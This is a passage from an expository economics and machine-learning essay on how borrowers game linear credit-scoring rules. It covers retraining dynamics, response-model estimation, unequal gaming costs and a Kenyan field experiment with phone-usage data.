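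The distribution map also assumes that the same rule always produces the same data, regardless of earlier rules. This fits Hennessy and Goodhart's model, in which each person lives for one period and every rule applies to a new cohort. It fits real credit scoring less well, because an applicant who opened two credit lines to score better under last year's rule still has them this year. The version of the credit simulator in the software package WhyNot has a setting that carries applicants' earlier changes forward, but it is off by default.

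Neither Perdomo and colleagues nor Hennessy and Goodhart work out what retraining does in this model. In the running example, the clean rule is $5 + x$ and $c = 1$, so under absolute costs everyone in the first cohort reports $x + 1$. Their outcomes are still $5 + x$, which equals 4 plus the reported value, so an unpenalized regression on the new data gives $4 + x$, provided each cohort is large enough for noise to average out. The slope hasn't changed, so the next cohort games by the same amount and refitting gives the same rule. One round of retraining therefore produces Hennessy and Goodhart's correction without the lender needing to know $c$. The same happens for any positive $c$, even where the theorem gives no guarantee, as long as each refit can set the intercept freely.

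Under relative costs, a posted slope of $p$ leads people to report $x(1 + p/c)$. The best slope on those reports is

$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{b}{1+p/c}.$$

With $b = c = 1$, the slopes are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 3/5, 5/8 and so on, approaching 0.618, the corrected slope from the previous section. The table follows people whose true $x$ is 3, for whom the correct prediction is 8.

| Cohort | Posted slope | Reported x | Prediction |
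|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.00 | 11.00 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 4.50 | 7.25 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 5.00 | 8.33 |
| 4 | 3/5 | 4.80 | 7.88 |
| 5 | 5/8 | 4.88 | 8.05 |
| Limit | 0.618 | 4.85 | 8.00 |

The slope overshoots because each refit corrects for the gaming that the last rule caused, and the new rule then causes less gaming. Hennessy and Goodhart suggest also reading their corrected slopes as a forecast of how regression coefficients will shift from clean to later data. In this example the forecast is right in the long run, but a researcher who checked after one round would find a slope of 0.5 and might conclude that gaming was worse than it is.

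When gaming is very cheap, the swings are large and die down slowly. With $c = 0.01$, the first five slopes are 1, 0.01, 0.50, 0.02 and 0.34, and they eventually converge to 0.095.

For a covariate with a negative slope, such as debt, retraining can fail. With $c = 1$ and a clean slope of −0.2, the posted slope moves from −0.2 to −0.25 to −0.267 and eventually settles at −0.276, the less steep of the two slopes that fully correct for the gaming. With a clean slope of −0.3, no posted slope can fully correct for it, as the previous section explained. Retraining then produces ever steeper slopes, −0.43, −0.53, −0.63, −0.81 and −1.62, and at the last of these the model implies that people report negative debts. The optimal slope in this example is −0.5, but no slope is stable under retraining.

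Whenever an exact correction exists, the corrected rule is stable and optimal. People with the same costs shift or stretch their covariates in the same way, so their reports contain the same information as the true values. No linear rule can then predict better than the clean fit, either on the existing data or after people respond to the rule. The next section drops the assumption that everyone responds alike, and the stable and optimal rules then differ.

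A penalty can also make retraining and the three-step method give different slopes. In the previous section's example, with a Ridge penalty of 1 and relative costs, the three-step method gave a slope of 0.5, which is optimal if the penalty counts as part of the loss. Retraining with the same penalty leads to a slope of 0.466. A lender who refits treats the reports as fixed, so they miss that a higher slope would make people inflate their covariates more. This inflation is useful here because it strengthens the rule's effect without adding to the penalty.

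Retraining corrects the rule only after some people have received bad predictions. In the absolute-cost example, predictions for the whole first cohort are 1 too high, and under relative costs several cohorts' predictions are wrong. The lender also has to wait for outcomes before each refit, which may take years for a loan. It may see outcomes only for the applicants it approved, a problem that Fybish and Susnjak list among the feedback loops in machine learning. The calculations above assume that it sees outcomes for all applicants.

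### Estimating how people respond

A lender can avoid most of the waiting by estimating the response directly. Lin and Zrnic (2024), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, propose a method with three steps:

1. Post a range of different rules, chosen at random, and record the data that each one brings about.
2. Choose a family of response models and find the member that best fits these data.
3. Use the fitted model to calculate the rule with the lowest performative risk, without posting anything further.

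In the running example with absolute costs, the lender might try slopes of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 on three groups of applicants. If the groups' average reported $x$ exceeds the clean average by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 respectively, then $1/c$ is 1 and the rule to post is $4 + x$. The lender needs only the new reports and its old clean data to work this out, so it doesn't have to wait to see who repays.

The assumed model will usually be somewhat wrong. Lin and Zrnic prove that the rule $\hat r$ chosen in this way satisfies

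$$\mathrm{PR}(\hat r)-\mathrm{PR}(r_O)\le 2\,(\text{misspecification error}+\text{statistical error}).$$

The misspecification error is the largest error, across all rules, that the best model in the family makes in predicting a rule's performative risk when fitted with unlimited data. The statistical error is the most that limited data can add to this. The factor of 2 arises because the method may underestimate the risk of the chosen rule by the sum of these errors and overestimate the risk of the truly optimal rule by the same amount.

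Suppose the lender assumes quadratic costs but the true exponent is 3. The three slopes then produce shifts of 0.71, 1 and 1.22. Fitting a straight line through zero puts $1/c$ at about 0.91, so the lender posts $4.09 + x$. Predictions are still about 0.09 too high, compared with 1 under the naive rule, so a crude model can remove most of the bias. Lin and Zrnic found a similar pattern in simulations with five features. Their method quickly came close to the optimal rule when the assumed exponent was right, and settled at a somewhat worse rule when the true exponent was 2.5 or 3.

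The alternative is to try out different rules without assuming a model of how people respond. Bandit algorithms do this, balancing testing new rules against using those that have done well. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that these algorithms can learn more from each trial here than in most applications, because the lender sees the whole dataset that results from a rule and can calculate how any other rule would have scored on it. They are still slow compared with the plug-in method. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the plug-in method's statistical error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ in the number of observations $n$, while the guarantee for the bandit algorithm that Lin and Zrnic use as a comparison shrinks like $n^{-1/(d+1)}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters in the rule.

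With 10,000 observations, the first rate gives an error of 0.01, while the second gives 0.22 for a rule with five parameters and 0.43 for a rule with ten. Halving the error takes four times as much data with the plug-in method, but 64 times as much with the bandit algorithm at five parameters and 2,048 times as much at ten. To reach 0.01 with ten parameters, the bandit algorithm would need $10^{22}$ observations.

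These numbers strongly support using a response model even when it is only roughly right. But the plug-in method's misspecification error never goes away, so the bandit algorithm would do better with enough data. Lin and Zrnic's bound also covers only the final rule, not the harm to applicants whom the lender scored with randomly chosen rules in the first step. A regulator might well object to that harm.

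*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods by how much the designer knows about the distribution map. It states that economists have concentrated on analytic solutions, which do not carry over to machine learning. This is only partly true of Hennessy and Goodhart's work. Their formulas depend on special cost functions, but their three-step method is numerical, and a lender can run it with any response model it has estimated.

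### Do people respond this precisely?

Hennessy and Goodhart's applicants know the rule exactly and respond in the way that is best for them. Most work on strategic classification assumes the same, but *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) argues that this is a poor assumption for yes-or-no decisions. People who gamed a threshold this way would have no reason to stop short of it or go past it, so scores would pile up exactly at the threshold and leave a gap just below it. The gap would remain even if gaming were harder for some people than for others.

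Real scores often look different. Jagadeesan and colleagues see no pile-up or gap in American credit scores from 2003, when lenders commonly used 620 as the cutoff for prime-rate loans. But lenders did not all use the same cutoff, which would blur any pile-up. Yelp restaurant ratings show no significant jump at the points where the site rounds to the next half star, even though restaurants can post fake reviews.

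New York's high school exit exams showed a jump in the number of students at the passing score, because teachers raised the marks of students who had just missed it. The jump disappeared after the state reformed grading in 2012. The standard model seems to fit people like these teachers, who know the threshold and can set the score themselves, better than it fits students or borrowers.

The assumption also makes stable rules fragile. In the earlier Jury example, the best bar was 12, and the qualified applicants between 10 and 12 gamed their way up to it. Suppose one applicant in ten never games. Anyone who reports a value between 10 and 12 must then be honest and qualified, so refitting lowers the bar to admit them. Unqualified applicants from below 10 then game their way to the new bar, and refitting raises it again. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove for a similar one-feature setting that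 no stable threshold exists whenever some people game and others don't, even if the share who don't is tiny.

They suggest a model in which each person reacts to a slightly wrong version of the rule. Scores then spread out smoothly around the threshold, and stable thresholds exist again, at least in the local sense that no small change would improve the fit. The best threshold is also lower than when people respond to the exact rule, so qualified people put less effort into reaching it.

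A linear score avoids the pile-up and the gap, because every extra point is worth something to everyone and people change their covariates smoothly as the slopes change. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite Hennessy and Goodhart among the economists who study regression. If some people don't game a linear score, the fitted slope still changes smoothly, so the endless cycling they describe need not occur. Their doubts about perfect information and exact responses still apply to linear scores. They point to a field experiment in Kenya in which people who saw a rule's weights tended to change their behavior in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. Many lenders also turn a linear score into a yes-or-no decision by approving everyone above a cutoff. The problems with thresholds then return, because an applicant gains nothing from extra points that leave them below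 the cutoff.

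## When people differ in how easily they can game

The corrections described so far can undo manipulation because people with the same true covariate submit the same report. If one of them can game more easily than another, and the lender can't tell which, their reports will differ for a reason that may be unrelated to the outcome.

In the running example, the clean rule is $5 + x$ and costs are absolute and quadratic with $c = 1$. Now suppose half the applicants can't game at all. Someone who reports 4 may have a true $x$ of 4, or may have a true $x$ of 3 and have added 1. The first should get a prediction of 9 and the second 8, but a rule based on the report alone must give both the same prediction. If the lender keeps the slope at 1 and lowers the intercept by the average manipulation of 0.5, both get 8.5.

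### Why the lender should underweight the data

Let $x$ have a variance of 1, let the ability to game be unrelated to $x$, and let the lender always set the intercept so that predictions are right on average. With a posted slope of $p$, half the applicants add $p$ to their covariate, which raises their predictions by $p^2$ relative to everyone else's. Leaving out the noise that no rule can predict, the average squared error is

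$$(1-p)^2+\frac{p^4}{4}.$$

The first term is the loss from moving the slope away from its clean value of 1. The second is the variance of an advantage that only half the applicants have.

| Posted slope | Advantage of those who can game | Squared error | Average spending on gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (clean) | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.25 |
| 0.848 (stable) | 0.72 | 0.152 | 0.18 |
| 0.771 (optimal) | 0.59 | 0.141 | 0.15 |

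The stable and optimal slopes now differ, and a lender that posts the optimal slope, 0.771, will be tempted to change it. A slope of 0.871 best fits the reports that come in under 0.771, and would cut the error on those reports from 0.141 to 0.129. But if the lender posts 0.871, the applicants who can game will game more, and the error will rise to 0.160. Further refitting leads to the stable slope and an error of 0.152. To keep the error at 0.141, the lender has to keep the slope at 0.771 even though a higher slope would fit its data better.

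Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik established this result more generally in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2020). In their model, people differ both in their natural level of the covariate and in how easily they can change it, and costs are quadratic. Because the stable slope minimizes error on the existing data, and error changes little near its minimum, a slightly flatter slope barely worsens the fit. It also reduces gaming, which makes the reports noticeably more informative. A decision maker should therefore commit in advance to giving manipulable data less weight than the best-fitting slope would.

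In the example, this commitment improves accuracy fairly little. Moving from the clean slope to the stable one removes 0.098 of the squared error, and moving on to the optimal slope removes another 0.011. Gamba and Hennessy likewise found that stable and optimal models of credit risk were numerically similar when costs were quadratic.

With several covariates, though, refitting can perform badly. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, simulated a rule with three covariates, in which half the people could game ten times as easily as the rest. The most predictive covariate was also the easiest to change. Refitting kept swinging between giving it a large weight and a small one, even after a thousand rounds. The clean rule had a squared error of about 4,200 once people responded to it, and the refitted rules in the last two rounds had errors of about 8,400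 and 1,100. A rule chosen to account for people's responses had an error of 6.9. These parameters are deliberately harsh. More than half of the clean rule's error is a bias that a lower intercept would remove, but the rest comes from unequal gaming.

### When one firm scores and another decides

A credit bureau usually computes the score, and a lender decides what to do with it. In *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019), the economist Ian Ball showed that this division of roles limits how far the bureau can underweight the data. If the score depends on one covariate and the bureau shrinks its slope, a lender who knows this will scale the score back up. Applicants will then respond to the lender's scaling, which brings back the stable slope.

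With several covariates, the bureau can still choose their relative weights. Ball found that the most accurate score underweights some covariates to discourage gaming. It overweights others so that the score is right on average and the lender can use it without adjusting it.

Suppose the example has a second covariate that can't be gamed. It is unrelated to the first but has the same variance and the same clean slope of 1. A bureau that controlled the final decision would choose slopes of 0.771 and 1. But these scores would understate the differences between applicants, so a lender would stretch them by about 5%. The best slopes that leave the lender no reason to do this are about 0.80 and 1.06. The squared error is then 0.145, compared with 0.141 if the bureau could bind the lender and 0.152 if the lender saw both covariates and weighted them itself. A bureau can therefore improve predictions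 by withholding the covariates and passing on only the score.

### When gaming is informative

So far the ability to game has been unrelated to the outcome, but it may help predict it. Suppose that applicants who can game have outcomes 1 higher than other applicants with the same $x$, perhaps because both reflect skill with money. Their outcomes are $6 + x$, while everyone else's are still $5 + x$. If the lender posts the rule $5 + x$, those who can game add 1 and the rule predicts every outcome correctly. Without gaming, the lender couldn't tell the two groups apart, and the best rule, $5.5 + x$, would have a squared error of 0.25.

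Björkegren and colleagues explain that a lender should tend to give manipulable covariates more weight when people who game easily have better outcomes, and less when they have worse ones. Professional fraudsters presumably have worse outcomes. The lender therefore needs to know both how much gaming ability varies and how it relates to the outcome, and clean data contain no information about either.

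### When it pays to have everyone game

Frankel and Kartik's advice to flatten the slope also depends on whether people can choose how much to game. If they can, and their costs are quadratic, a steeper slope always widens the gap in gaming between people who game easily and people who don't. If gaming is all or nothing, a steep enough slope can close that gap by getting everyone to game, as in Gamba and Hennessy's model.

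A linear version shows when this pays. Suppose each applicant can either raise $x$ by exactly 1 or leave it alone, and the cost of raising it is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across applicants. At a posted slope of $p$ (up to 1), a share $p$ of them will raise it. If $x$ again has a variance of 1 and the lender adjusts the intercept, the squared error is

$$(b-p)^2+p^3(1-p).$$

With a clean slope of 0.5, the lender should flatten the slope to about 0.39, which lowers the error from 0.063 to 0.048. With a clean slope of 0.9, nine applicants in ten would game at that slope, and the error would be 0.073. If the lender raises the slope to 1, everyone games, so the lender can subtract 1 from every prediction and lower the error to 0.01. However, the applicants' average spending on gaming rises from about 0.41 to 0.5.

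Gamba and Hennessy's own model is closer to actual lending. A logit or probit function turns the borrower's score, $a + bx$, into a probability of repayment between 0 and 1. The lender then charges an interest rate at which its expected return equals the risk-free rate, so the gain from a higher score depends on where the borrower starts. In the logit case, if the risk-free rate is zero and the lender recovers nothing after a default, the interest rate is $e^{-z}$ for a score of $z$. Raising the score from 1 to 1.5 lowers the rate from 37% to 22%, while raising it from 3 to 3.5 lowers it only from 5% to 3%. Riskier borrowers therefore have more reason to game, which narrows the reported differences between risky and safe borrowers.

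Whenever the clean slope is above zero, a stable model in this setting has a lower intercept or a lower slope than the clean model, or both. If gaming is all or nothing and the clean slope is high enough, there can be a stable model in which everyone games. It keeps the clean slope, and its predictions are as good as if gaming were impossible. A lender that started with the clean model would reach this one after refitting once. The result requires that everyone can game by the same amount and that no one's cost of gaming is too high. If some borrowers never game, a steeper slope only increases the advantage of the others.

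### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested a correction for unequal gaming on real people. They worked with the Busara Center, a research organization in Nairobi, to enroll 1,557 smartphone owners and install an app that recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, such as calls made and battery level. The American Economic Review published the paper in 2026, according to EconPapers, but the main results below come from the October 2025 version.

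The app imitated the digital lenders that give small loans on the basis of such data. These lenders have good reason to worry about gaming. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a scam artist had used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's rule, and then took $30,000 in a day. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans, so the app paid weekly rewards instead. Each week they randomly assigned participants a challenge of one of three types:

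- In control weeks, people received the same payment whatever they did with their phones. This gave the researchers clean data.
- In simple challenges, the app paid for one behavior at a randomly chosen rate, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) per incoming call. The researchers used the responses to estimate the costs of gaming.
- In complex challenges, which came in the last part of the study, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they were high earners. The researchers varied whether the guess came from a standard rule or an adjusted one, and whether participants saw the weights.

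The cost model is Hennessy and Goodhart's quadratic one with absolute costs, except that $c$ varies by behavior and by person. The table gives estimates for a person of baseline gaming ability and the response each implies.

| Behavior | Estimated c (cents per action squared) | Extra actions if each earns 1 cent |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Sending or receiving a text in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
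| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Receiving texts from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

People who described their technical skills as advanced found gaming about 9% easier than others did, but observable traits like this one did not explain most of the variation. A person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change their behavior twice as easily as one at the 10th. People's responses were roughly proportional to the reward, as quadratic costs imply, but they seemed to respond less to penalties than to payments.

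The standard rule was a Lasso regression on the control weeks. The researchers built the adjusted rule with essentially the three-step method described earlier, but averaged over random draws from the estimated distribution of gaming ability because a lender wouldn't know how easily a given applicant can game. Both rules used at most three behaviors. When predicting income, the standard rule deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, while the adjusted rule deducted 0.107 cents. The adjusted rule also replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which are harder to manipulate. The weight on outgoing calls fell less, from 0.625 to 0.542.

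The next table shows the root mean squared error, in dollars, between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them given their true characteristics. It combines income, intelligence, marital status and several other outcomes.

| Condition | Standard rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, with no reason to game | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Complex challenge, weights secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
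| Complex challenge, weights disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |
| Model's forecast for disclosed weights | 7.78 | 4.02 |

When people saw the weights, the adjusted rule's error was 11% lower, a statistically significant difference ($p = 0.021$). For income alone, the errors were $3.68 and $3.48, but with only 164 weekly observations the difference could easily be chance ($p = 0.495$). Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so neither rule could have predicted it well.

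The 11% probably overstates what a typical lender would gain. In the published article's online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain that they chose outcomes partly because the standard and adjusted rules for them differed. This criterion wasn't in their preregistered plan, and they acknowledge that it favors outcomes that are sensitive to gaming. But the advantage doesn't seem to come from testing the rules on the same people whose responses were used to estimate the costs of gaming. When the researchers left out anyone who had earlier done a simple challenge for a behavior in the rule, the errors under disclosure were $4.68 for the standard rule and $4.11 for the adjusted one.

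### The price of disclosure

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Disclosing the adjusted rule instead gave an error 9.3% above that of the secret standard rule, so the adjustment removed about 59% of the error added by disclosure. Columbia University's project page, *Manipulation-Proof Prediction*, calls the tradeoff between transparency and performance small in this setting. That seems fair only for the adjusted rule. A lender interested only in accuracy would still have done better to keep either rule secret.

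However, a few weeks of secrecy may be a poor guide to what happens over years. Participants who didn't see the weights mostly failed to guess them, and only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behavior were in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% for participants who saw the weights. Real borrowers can share what they learn and try again, and a lender that relies on secrecy may not notice when they have worked out the rule.

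### How well must the lender know the costs?

The experiment shows that a lender can estimate the cost function that Hennessy and Goodhart take as known, but only with considerable effort. The first two kinds of challenge took 19 weeks, and the estimates were still rough. The model predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule, but the actual error was $4.64.

The adjusted rule performed well anyway. In the appendix, Björkegren and colleagues suggest that their method works by avoiding rules that are prone to gaming, so it may not need precise cost estimates. This is encouraging for a lender choosing which covariates to rely on, but less so for one that wants to subtract the exact Goodhart bias from the intercept, because that calculation depends on the level of gaming.

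Knowing the average cost of gaming would not have been enough either. At the estimated costs, a person of baseline ability who gamed the standard income rule could raise their payment by only about 5 cents, which is small compared with an error of more than $3.50. Most of the harm the model predicted for this rule must therefore come from a few people who game far more easily. When the researchers removed the unexplained variation in gaming ability from their model, it ranked the disclosed rules by accuracy no better than a model with no gaming.

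But they knew less about this variation than about any other part of the model. They had to choose how much of the estimated variation to treat as real rather than noise, and they initially chose a value large enough to make the adjusted rule differ meaningfully from the standard one. They later checked that value against people's behavior and kept it in all but one week.

Surveying people is a cheaper way to estimate manipulation costs than running an experiment. The researchers asked 171 people, mostly online workers and a few experts, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments for various behaviors. The resulting estimates had a correlation of only 0.30 with the experimental ones. The survey answers implied that calls were about 1.4 times as costly to manipulate as texts, whereas the ratio in the experiment was about 14. Yet in simulations of the disclosed income rule, adjusting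 for the survey estimates produced about four-fifths of the improvement that the experimental ones did. For intelligence, the survey estimates made almost no difference, but the experimental ones barely helped either.
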